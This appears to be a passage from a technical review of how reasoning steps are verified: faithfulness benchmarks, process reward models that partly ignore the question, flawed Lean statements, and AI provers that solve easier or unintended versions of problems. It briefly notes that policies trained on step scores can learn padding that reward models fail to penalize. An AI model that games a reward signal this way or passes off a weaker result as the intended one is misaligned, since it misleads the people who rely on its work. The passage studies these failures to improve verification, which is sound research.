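Four human annotators, working in two pairs, labelled the test set of 437 chains with 2,044 steps. Both members of a pair labelled every step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for whether a step was faithful and 0.75 for its error category.

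| Dataset | Kind of question | Unfaithful steps |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Several documents | 44.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several documents | 49.0% |
| LogiQA | Deduction from one passage | 29.4% |
| ReClor | Deduction from one passage | 30.8% |

Pham and colleagues suggest that questions about several documents are harder because each link between passages is another chance for the model to make a mistake. The amount of text may also matter, since the median context was 1,562 words for these questions and 128 for the deductive ones.

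None of these percentages measures how often unfaithful steps occur in ordinary use. The researchers chose test chains that were hard to judge, so easy chains, which presumably contain many plainly correct steps, are underrepresented. The selection also left out blatant errors that all three judges caught, so the ordinary rate can't be calculated from these figures. The same caution applies to comparisons between models, whose rates ranged from 16.1% for Gemma-4-31B to 58.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger open models generally made fewer unfaithful steps than smaller ones, which is at least what one would expect.

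*StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study without this selection, also found a high rate. People labeled 181 steps from a 7-billion-parameter model that searched for its own documents, and 59% had a gap between the claim and the evidence. The paper distinguishes evidence that contradicts the claim, evidence about the wrong thing, and relevant evidence that doesn't go far enough. GRACE would probably count the last of these as a groundedness violation. Evidence about the wrong thing often comes from a faulty search, a problem GRACE avoids by supplying the documents. The model answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so the 59% describes a small model working on questions that were mostly too hard for it.

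### Right answers after unfaithful steps

Of the GRACE test chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% reached the right answer, so checking only final answers would miss about half of the flawed chains in this set. The share of right answers that came from flawed reasoning is a different figure, because it also depends on how many fully faithful chains were right.

Luck explains some of this, since a guess among the four options on the exam questions is right a quarter of the time. But the Wikipedia questions have no options, and the figure there was slightly higher, at 51.6% compared with 47.3%.

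Chain D, whose errors cancel, is a chain of this kind. The two cases that Pham and colleagues describe in detail are milder.

In the first example, a model had to name the main airport of the city where a footballer's club was based. It wrote that the club was in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, which is true but appears nowhere in the supplied documents. The final answer, Stockholm Arlanda, was correct. That would satisfy someone who only wanted the airport, but a lawyer or an auditor might need every claim to come from the documents, and the next claim the model recalls from memory might be wrong.

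In the second case, the principle is that a seller commits fraud by knowingly passing off a defective item as sound. A man sells a bicycle with bad brakes and describes it as being in good condition, though he knows very little about it. The model first wrote that this fitted the principle. Its next step corrected this by stating that the man hadn't known about the brakes, and the model went on to choose the right option, so the unfaithful step did no harm.

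The 49.5% covers cancelling errors, true claims from memory, corrected mistakes and probably some errors that never affected the answer. These differ a lot in how much they should worry a user, but Pham and colleagues don't report how common each is.

In the airport case, the third step repeats the ungrounded claim that the club is based in Stockholm, but the annotators labelled the step faithful. GRACE's definition of faithfulness covers the claims that a step introduces, so a claim carried over from an earlier step apparently doesn't count again. Soundness is stricter, since a step that rests on an ungrounded claim is unsound. If the annotators consistently labelled such steps faithful, the test set has a higher share of unsound steps than unfaithful ones.

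### How well models find unfaithful steps

Pham and colleagues gave several models the context, the question, the chain and the list of categories, and had them label every step. The step F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful steps that the model flags). The category F1 score measures how well the model identifies the type of error, averaged over the four categories in each track.

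| Model | Step F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 75.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on GRACE | 66.0 | 58.0 |

A checker that called every step unfaithful would have an average step F1 of about 55 if the score is calculated for unfaithful steps, as is usual. The two small models scored lower without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helped them a great deal, and Pham and colleagues then used a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter checker as a reward in training.

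The score of 81.5 shouldn't be taken as the best a checker can do on everyday text, because the test was built to be hard and newer models have since overtaken those at the top of the table. The ranking is also biased against both Qwen3.5 models in the table, which were among the three judges whose disagreements determined the test set. Whenever the judges disagreed about a step, at least one was wrong, so the selection favoured cases these models find difficult. Gemini and GPT-5.4 didn't have this disadvantage, which may explain some of their lead.

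Every model in the table was worse at naming an error than at noticing one. Noticing that something is wrong may be enough to reject a chain, but it is less useful for repairing one, because the repair depends on the type of error. The model should withdraw a step that contradicts the document, but it should reread the document if a step wrongly treats information as missing.

### Judging the whole chain or one step at a time

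A process reward model scores each step before the later ones exist, so it matters whether a checker needs to see the whole chain. Pham and colleagues compared two ways of checking. In one, the model saw the complete chain and labelled all its steps in a single pass. In the other, it saw the chain only up to the current step and labelled just that step.

| Model | Step F1, whole chain | Step F1, one step at a time |
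|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 65.8 | 62.7 |

Gemma lost ten points and Qwen3.5-27B gained one. On the multi-document questions, Gemma's category F1 rose from 58.9 to 70.2 when it judged one step at a time, but its step F1 fell from 77.3 to 65.2.

Gemma's loss is not good evidence against local checking, because both kinds of judge had the documents, the question and all the earlier steps. The one-step judge lacked only the later steps. A checker that tests only validity gets much less information, and the experiment doesn't measure how well it would do.

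Later steps can help a judge assess earlier ones. In the bicycle case, the second step shows what was wrong with the first. The human annotators could also see the whole chain, so their labels may favour a judge that sees it too. But You et al. argue that language models have difficulty setting aside earlier errors when they judge a whole chain at once. Both effects may be real, and which is stronger may depend on the model.

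The evidence for showing a checker the earlier steps is stronger. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a product description that says "Its body is made of titanium". A checker can't compare this with the specifications without identifying which of two phones "its" refers to. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check each sentence with the preceding ones in view. It beat the strongest comparable checkers by more than 10 points on sentences chosen because they depend on earlier ones, but by less than a point on standard single-sentence tests (73.5 compared with 72.8). Its training data included sentences that depend on earlier ones, so seeing more text doesn't account for all of the larger gain.

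In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues found that combining a model's verdicts on separate steps worked much better than asking it for one verdict on the whole chain. PaLM 2 scored 76.4 with separate verdicts and 61.9 with a single one, and GPT-3 scored 71.9 and 35.6. But the single verdict was a plain yes or no, whereas GRACE's whole-chain judges had to explain and label every step. Separate verdicts may have worked better in REVEAL because they made the model consider each step, which it can also do with the whole chain in view.

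The list of error categories made a more consistent difference. When Pham and colleagues removed it and told the models only to label each step of the whole chain as faithful or unfaithful, Gemma-4-31B's step F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 68.7. Both models still had the same documents, but they missed more errors without the list.

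## Whether reward models check a solution against its question

Unlike the judges in GRACE, a process reward model is not instructed to compare each step with the context. It learns to use the question only where the step labels depend on it. Many labels don't depend on the question; for example, a step such as 5 + 6 = 12 is wrong whatever the question was.

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the question by changing the question, leaving the solution alone and scoring it again.

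### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They used four reward models from 2024, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Two were process reward models from Skywork, built on Qwen 2.5. The other two, a process reward model and an outcome reward model, came from the RLHFlow project and were built on Llama 3.1. The solutions came from Qwen and Llama models working on five sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. For the process reward models, the score of a solution was the score of its last step.

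The researchers removed the question, swapped it for the question of another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In other runs they kept the question and removed the first half of the steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They measured how much each change moved the score, regardless of direction.

With the smaller Skywork model, removing the question generally changed scores the least. Removing all the steps and keeping the answer changed them much more. Among the changes to the question, altering its numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, and swapping it for another question had a moderate effect.

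Removing the question also had little effect on how the model ranked solutions. Xu and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Whether the model ranked 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per problem, the correlation with its original ranking was highest when they removed the question and much lower when they removed the first half of the steps.

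Finally, they used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average accuracy on four of the problem sets. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated the solutions for the Skywork rows, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the other rows.

| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
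| Skywork 1.5B, process | 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, process | 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, process | 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated the role of understanding the problem. The results in the "No question" column seem to support this. With the smaller Skywork model, hiding the question lowered the result by only 0.4 points.

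### Why a missing question costs so little

I think best-of-N selection is a poor test of whether a reward model uses the question. All the candidates attempt the same problem, so the reward model can often pick the best one from the solutions alone. For example, a scorer that has never seen the leaflet about Mrs Ito's tablets can still prefer chain A to a version that ends with 28 / 2 = 13, by spotting the arithmetic error. It can't choose between chain A and chain B this way, because they differ only in whether a box holds 28 tablets or 24. A scorer's accuracy without the question therefore depends on how many of the policy model's mistakes are visible in the working. Solutions to word problems also tend to repeat the facts they use, so the scorer can infer much of the question from them.

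The Skywork rows also had little accuracy to lose. The Qwen model solved 64.4% of the problems without any selection, and the smaller reward model added 2.1 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 0.4 points, or about a fifth. On MATH500, the smaller reward model did slightly better without the question, at 86.0% compared with 85.4%, a difference of three problems. The weaker Llama policy left more room for improvement. There the outcome reward model added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, and on GSM8K alone removing the question lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 68.6%.

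The comparison with removed steps is not quite fair either. A solution without its second half usually has no final answer, so its score should change.

The last column of the table, however, suggests that the question does matter. Swapping the question would have no effect if a reward model ignored it, but the swap removed about half of the smaller Skywork model's contribution and nearly all of the larger one's. With the Llama reward models, the swap made selection slightly worse than no selection.

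The reaction to changed numbers supports this. If Jeff's work is 8 miles away in the question but 3 miles away in the solution, the solution is wrong, and a good checker should change its score a lot. So these models do use the question when it conflicts with the solution, but removing the question leaves no conflict to detect, and the score mostly stays the same.

A reward model that only matched numbers would catch the wrong box size in chain B but accept chain C, which leaves out the age rule.

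### Pairing solutions with the wrong question

Xu and colleagues measured only the size of each change, so their test can't distinguish a score that rightly fell from one that wrongly rose. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also recorded whether each score rose or fell. They altered solutions and questions from ProcessBench and scored them with two 7-billion-parameter reward models, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen team. Both models give scores from 0 to 1. They used the last step's score from Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, and the lowest step score from Qwen's model, which looks for the first error.

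GPT-4o wrote the altered versions. In one example, the solution calculates how far Jeff walks if he makes 5 round trips a week to his work, 3 miles away. The researchers paired this solution with a question about the length of a red rope, or with the same question changed to 8 miles and 7 round trips. In other cases they kept the question unchanged and inserted a false assumption into the solution, or reworded a step without changing its meaning.

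| Change | Mean change in score, Qwen | Mean change in score, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Step reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |

The paper reports conflicting results for unrelated questions. According to its main text, Skywork's model reliably penalized the mismatch, with most score changes clustered around −0.8, while Qwen's model largely failed to detect it and its scores stayed high. But in the appendix, the source of the table above, Skywork's scores fell less on average than Qwen's.

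The two accounts of Skywork can't both be right. The appendix gives a mean change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the changes could have been −0.8 or lower, far too few for reliable detection. The appendix lists the same mean and standard deviation for Skywork when the question was removed, so one of the two rows may be a copying mistake. Until someone reruns the test, it is unclear how well Skywork's model detects an unrelated question.

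The result for Qwen is more certain, because in both accounts its model reacts much less to an unrelated question than to changed numbers. It should do the reverse, since a solution about Jeff's walk to work is at least on the right subject when the question gives a different distance, but is useless when the question is about a rope.

A possible explanation is that the model detects contradictions better than it detects missing support, which Pham and colleagues call groundedness violations. "Jeff walks 3 miles" contradicts a question in which he walks 8. A question about a rope does not mention Jeff, so it contradicts nothing in the solution, and each step still follows from the one before. The results of Xu and colleagues fit this, since changing the numbers affected the scores more than swapping the question did. Neither paper tested the explanation directly.

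### False assumptions and harmless changes

The inserted assumptions test grounding by changing the solution while keeping the question the same. The paper's example adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a solution about finding a remainder, though the problem doesn't justify this assumption. Qwen's model often detected such additions. Many of its scores fell by a full point, though a substantial number hardly changed. The mean change was −0.78, which would correspond to detecting 78% of the additions if every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same.

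Skywork's scores fell by only 0.15 on average. The model's training partly explains this apparent failure to check the reasoning. Its score estimates the chance of success, and an assumption that no later step uses has little effect on that chance because it doesn't change the answer. Qwen's model looks for errors, so it should be more likely to penalize the assumption even if it turns out to be harmless. A reward model that only predicts success is therefore a poor choice for ensuring that each premise comes from the question.

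Skywork's scores fell by less in most of the tests, which may be partly because they started lower, since a score that starts at 0.4 can't fall by 0.8.

Rewording had almost no effect on either model, and neither did making a step longer or shorter, so the large drops weren't just a reaction to unfamiliar text. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) found less stability when they tested five process reward models on 4,687 solutions without altering the questions. When they inserted steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, the score from Qwen's model rose by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions.

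How the step scores are combined may account for some of the difference. Suppose a solution has four steps with an average score of 0.6. Adding two restatements that score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.7, although the solution contains nothing new. The lowest score, which Tiwari and colleagues used for Qwen, can't rise unless the added text changes the scores of the original steps.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" rather than "reasoning verifiers", partly because scores rose in a training experiment while accuracy stayed near zero. For Qwen's model, the test with changed numbers is strong evidence against that description. The solution was identical in both conditions, and so equally fluent, yet its score fell by 0.85. A fairer conclusion is that these models check some links between question and solution, especially the numbers,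 and that a high score is weak evidence that the solution matches the question.

### Why training allows the gap

Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar problem, and its cause is easier to see. Such a model is given a prompt with two responses and learns to score the preferred one higher. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that each pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. The model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning which responses people tend to like, without using the prompt. When the researchers replaced the prompts given to one such model with random ones from the same dataset, the gaps between the two responses' scores changed little.

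Mao and colleagues divide each gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They calculate the score gap under many prompts, giving more weight to prompts that were likely to produce the two responses. They then find the constant c for which

average of σ(gap − c) = 1/2

where σ is the function that turns a score gap into the probability of preferring one response. After subtracting c, the model has no overall preference between the responses, so c is the part of the gap that doesn't depend on the prompt. For example, if the gap is 2.0 under the original prompt and 1.0 under another with equal weight, c is 1.5. Only 0.5 of the original gap then comes from the prompt. Training first on pairs with a small c gave better results than ordinary training in their experiments.

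A process reward model trained on step labels can learn the same shortcut. Its training set normally pairs each solution with the question it was written for, and seldom includes solutions that are correct for another question but labelled wrong for the one given. Training therefore does little to teach the model to check a solution against its question.

Adding such examples could still help, even though Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) decided against a similar approach when they built training data for *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They considered taking wrong steps from other problems, but unrelated steps are often too easy to reject, so they used later steps from the same solution, which are relevant but come too early. Their reasoning makes sense for single steps, because a stray line about a rope conflicts with the earlier steps of a solution about Jeff. A whole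 solution about Jeff has no such internal conflict, so the mismatch only shows when the solution is compared with the question, and Qwen's model handled that case badly.

The gap extends to questions about images. According to *Grounding the Score* (2026), standard reward models for this task score steps as if the policy model had read the image correctly, so the scores do not distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

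### Newer and generative reward models

Some newer reward models depend heavily on the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) tested three reward models that score whole responses, giving each one the original prompt, a generic prompt or a wrong one. For a model built on Qwen3-8B, one measure of performance fell from 0.44 with the original prompt to −0.01 with a generic one and −0.14 with a random wrong one. The same measure fell less for the Tulu 3 reward model, from 0.39 to 0.17 with a generic prompt. These results show that learned reward models don't inevitably ignore the prompt, but they don't settle how step scores behave, because none of the three is a process reward model.

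Generative process reward models are more direct successors to the models Xu and Tiwari tested. They write out an assessment of each step before giving a verdict, so they could in principle reread the question and compare the step with it. Agrawal and colleagues compare several of them on PRMBench, where the errors are in the steps and each solution is paired with the right question.

| Reward model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
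|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B (generative) | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B (generative) | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The generative models rejected more wrong steps, but they also rejected more correct ones. With the two columns weighted equally, GenPRM averages 63%, the same as Qwen's model, so it seems to be stricter rather than better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. ThinkPRM does somewhat better, at 67%. These results don't measure how either model would judge a solution to a different problem.

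A written assessment doesn't guarantee that the model made the right comparison, either. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from the Qwen team and two universities, reports that generative reward models and language-model judges can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons, because developers train and test them on the verdict alone.

A separate check that the solution answers its question may work better than relying on a general verifier to compare the two. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of language-model agents for proving open mathematical problems, repeatedly found that a single agent missed critical issues when it had to check the problem statement, citations, logic and individual steps together. The mismatches were also much harder to notice than the one in the rope example. Some of the proofs were plausible, and possibly correct, but the model had subtly changed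 the theorem it was supposed to prove.

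## Missing steps, unneeded steps and answers to a different question

A chain of thought can fail even if every step is correct. It can overlook a condition or case that matters, include steps that don't contribute to the answer, or end by answering a different question. Labels that grade one step at a time can miss these failures, which depend on the whole chain.

Chain C leaves out the age rule, so it gives Mrs Ito 7 days instead of 14. A model can also leave out a case. When asked for every number whose square is 9, it might write that 3 × 3 = 9 and answer 3, omitting −3.

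Chain C fails only because the model stopped after the division, 28 / 4 = 7, and gave 7 as the answer. The same lines would have begun a correct solution if the model had added, "That is for the full adult dose. Mrs Ito takes half, so her box lasts twice as long, 14 days."

### Which labels notice the omission

A labeller who checks the division in chain C will mark it correct. The rollout label may still drop at that step, because it measures how often a model reaches the right answer from that point. Suppose the model writing the completions applies the age rule in 3 of 8 rollouts after the line about the box, but in only 1 of 8 after the division, because most completions then just report the 7. The table also includes the false box size from chain D, with completions by the same model.

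| Step | Checked against the leaflet | Soft rollout label | Hard rollout label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A box holds 28 tablets" (chain C) | Correct | 0.375 | 1 |
| "At 4 a day, 28 / 4 = 7" (chain C) | Correct | 0.125 | 1 |
| "A box holds 56 tablets" (chain D) | Wrong | 0.625 | 1 |

The soft rollout label drops at the division, so it detects the omission that the correctness label missed. The correctness label does catch the false box size, but the soft label scores it above the true one, because the 5 in 8 completions that leave out the age rule now reach 14 days by luck.

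Hard labels are worse here because a step is labeled 1 if even one completion succeeds. If each completion has a one-in-eight chance of recovering the rule, at least one of eight will succeed about 66% of the time, and the division will be labeled 1. Otherwise, the rollouts locate the error at the division, while a careful judge locates it at the answer. The Qwen team's filter would then discard the example, since it keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agree on the first error.

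The drop also depends on which model writes the completions. A model that habitually rereads the question might recover the rule 7 times in 8, so the label would barely fall. The label would still be a reasonable estimate of whether the chain can reach the right answer, but a reward model trained on it would learn little about omissions.

Defenders of step labels can reply that a judge with the whole leaflet can check more than the arithmetic and mark the first step that needed the missing rule. In chain C, that step is the answer itself, so the judge has to compare it with the question. A judge who marks the division as wrong instead would also penalize the correct solution, which makes the same division and then doubles the 7.

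The reply also requires a lot of the judge. To notice that a rule is missing, the judge must work out which rules apply to Mrs Ito, which is a good part of solving the problem. This is easy with a three-line leaflet and much harder with a hundred-clause contract. Where an answer key exists, checking the final answer against it catches chain C immediately, which is a good reason to keep checking answers as well as steps.

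### Coherence and utility

Lee and Hockenmaier use two further criteria, coherence and utility, that are close to these properties of the whole chain. A step is coherent if the earlier steps supply what it needs. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing before it explains the 42. Deleting a line from a correct solution can make the next line incoherent, because a reader can't see where it came from, even though it still follows from the question and so remains valid.

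How much a writer may leave out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators considered a necessary step and another did not.

Chain C passes this coherence test because none of its lines before the answer relies on the age rule. The test covers only gaps in the argument the model made, but the model should have made a different or longer argument.

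A step's utility is whether it helps reach the correct answer. One way to measure it is to compare the step with known solutions. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the step 5 + 7 = 12 is useful if it belongs to a solution such as 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. This comparison can penalize a correct solution that isn't among the known ones. The other way is to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step, as rollouts do.

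Utility in this second sense does not guarantee validity. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a ProcessBench result that 51.8% of solutions with correct answers to Omni-MATH's olympiad problems contained invalid reasoning.

### Testing for redundancy and missing prerequisites

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested whether models notice these faults. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 instances with 83,456 labelled steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the instances and approved over 92% of the changes. There are three categories:

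- Simplicity covers redundant and circular reasoning. If A leads directly to B, a redundant solution goes from A through an unneeded C to B. A circular one goes from A to C and back to A before reaching B.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, theorems applied where they don't hold, and false claims made with unwarranted confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing prerequisites and subtly altered statements. It also includes 165 correct solutions that take different routes, to test whether models accept them.

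In the missing-prerequisite cases, the solution lacks a condition or assumption that the argument needs. The score combines the F1 for correct steps with the F1 for wrong steps, and random guessing gets 50.

| Judge | Overall | Redundant steps | Circular reasoning | Soundness | Missing prerequisites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
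| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.9 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 57.0 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 45.7 | 47.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 25 models on missing prerequisites, at 63.3, although this score comes from a smaller sample of the benchmark. All 25 date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may well do better.

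The Qwen reward model had the highest soundness score but was close to chance on redundancy. That isn't surprising, because its training labels marked errors, and a redundant step can be correct. Such a step would usually have counted as neutral under the instructions that Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers. Whether it deserves a penalty is debatable. Rechecking a sum adds length but sometimes catches a mistake. However, a policy trained on step scores can learn to pad its solutions.

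Several reward models accepted most steps, whether correct or wrong. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepted fewer correct steps (89.0%) but rejected more wrong ones (49.8%).

One of the benchmark's examples shows how easily irrelevant steps can be confused with false ones. The problem is to multiply four expressions containing cosines, and the answer is 1/8. The solution correctly reduces them to a product of squared sines, then spends six steps on a formula for the sum of two sines, states that this doesn't help, and gives the right answer anyway. Song and colleagues label all six steps wrong, although the formula is true and the solution applies it correctly until the fifth of them, which miscalculates a value. A checker that tests only whether steps are true should accept the formula and would be marked wrong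 for it, while one that tests whether steps help should reject all six. Math-Shepherd's model scored all six steps between 72 and 79 out of 100, and GPT-4o gave each of them 0.

Lee and Hockenmaier found that models that did well on PRMBench's contradictions also tended to do well on its missing prerequisites. They conclude that skill at judging validity probably carries over to coherence. This may not be true of chain C. In the missing-prerequisite cases, the first wrong step comes on average at about step 6 of 13, so the omission usually makes a step in the middle of the solution wrong. These cases provide little evidence about chains that stay correct until the model stops too early.

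### Formal proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof is the strictest form of step checking. Lean's kernel checks every step and accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the theorem the user stated. It therefore rejects a proof that skips a case or stops halfway, whereas Balcan and colleagues note that their verifiers don't test for completion. But someone still has to translate the problem into a formal statement. If that person leaves out the age rule, Lean will accept a proof that Mrs Ito's box lasts 7 days.

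*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and found omissions of this kind. One problem requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which the two sides are equal, but its Lean version contains only the inequality. In an earlier version of another problem, the formal hypotheses contradicted one another, and because anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough.

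Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. A formula copied faithfully from a textbook can therefore mean something else in Lean.

These faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had proven defects and were unprovable as written. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Statements weaker than the original problem inflate scores, because a prover gets credit for proving something easier.

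Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes an error in the Lean version of Problem 480, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The formal statement required m ≠ 0 where its writer meant n ≠ 0. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, found a counterexample that relied on this mistake. The counterexample refuted the formal statement but had no bearing on the real problem, which Fan Chung and Ron Graham had already solved.

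Problem 124 is less clear-cut. In November 2025, Aristotle proved it in Lean without human help. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had posed this version in at least one source. But Erdős had posed two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof did not appear to address the harder version, from the original 1996 paper. Alexeev, who gave Aristotle the problem, thinks that Erdős probably intended a different formulation and may have overlooked how simple the later one was. If so, the mismatch began in Erdős's own restatement, and comparing the Lean code with that text would not have revealed it.

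### How often the statements are wrong

The best recent measurement comes from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements started at Google DeepMind. An audit of a fixed set of 100 found that 14 did not faithfully express the intended mathematics. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a prover could get credit for an easier result.

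The 14% is a lower bound, since the audit may have missed some errors. Half of the set consists of supporting statements, many of them simple tests of definitions. If those are wrong less often, the rate among the actual problems is higher than 14%.

Older collections did worse. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a popular set of competition problems. First drafts are worse still. According to *Lean-GAP* (2026), the team behind another benchmark, FormalMATH, rejected 60.7% of the draft Lean statements that had compiled before publishing it, because their meaning did not match the original.

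Automating the comparison is difficult. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that a leading translation model had a published accuracy of 97%, but only 67% when a Lean expert judged its output. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in 92 problems with known labels. It found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its reports were correct. Such reports can help decide what a person should read first, but they can't replace the person's review.

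Provers can help find faulty statements, which are often easy to prove or disprove. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs provers on both its statements and their negations, and most of the successes inspected turn out to involve faulty statements. A surprisingly easy proof or disproof is therefore a reason to reread the problem. This check can miss a subtly altered statement that remains hard.

### Correct answers to unintended questions

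Mismatches also occur when a system both reads and answers a problem in ordinary language. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 of its responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite grade on 200 of these, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 addressed the problem Erdős had meant, and the other 50 answered a different question, often a trivial one.

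The 79% shouldn't be taken as typical. These were unsolved problems, and a misreading often makes a problem much easier, so misread problems were more likely to be among those Aletheia could solve. Feng and colleagues trace most of the mismatches to ambiguous notation and definitions. The website explained its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. A step checker with only the same prompt could not have told which reading was intended.

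A system can also answer one part of a multi-part problem and appear to have answered all of it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) re-examine nine formal statements that an earlier project had resolved. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. For one of the others, the system had settled two of three parts, and for another it had settled only a variant.

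For their own benchmark of 68 open problems, Bloom selected the Lean statement that best represented each problem or reviewed a new one. A program then accepts a proof only if its theorem and all the definitions it depends on are identical to the approved ones. This prevents the model from changing the question, but it doesn't detect mistakes in the approved statement.

OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem relied on a similar safeguard. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version of the proof uses the statement already in the library, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation. The official problem lists four alternatives, and the proof establishes two of them, both for fluids under an outside force. Because the statement existed before the proof, the prover did not choose its wording, and anyone can see which alternatives the proof settles.

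## What happens when models are trained on step scores

A process reward model that overlooks padding does limited harm when it only ranks finished solutions, because it is choosing among solutions the policy model has already written. Reinforcement learning removes that limit because the policy gets a reward for each solution it writes and becomes more likely to write text like the best-rewarded ones. If some kind of bad text scores well, the policy will write more of it.

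### From a score to an update

The return of a step is the total reward from that step to the end of the solution:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(n)

Some trainers give later rewards less weight. They then subtract a baseline, roughly the expected return, from the actual return to get the step's advantage. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

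A popular method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from other solutions to the same problem. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the usual formula for a reward that depends only on the final answer:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the problem about Mrs Ito's tablets, and two of them reach the right answer, 14 days. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in the two right solutions gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. Training therefore penalizes a good step in a failed solution as much as the mistake.

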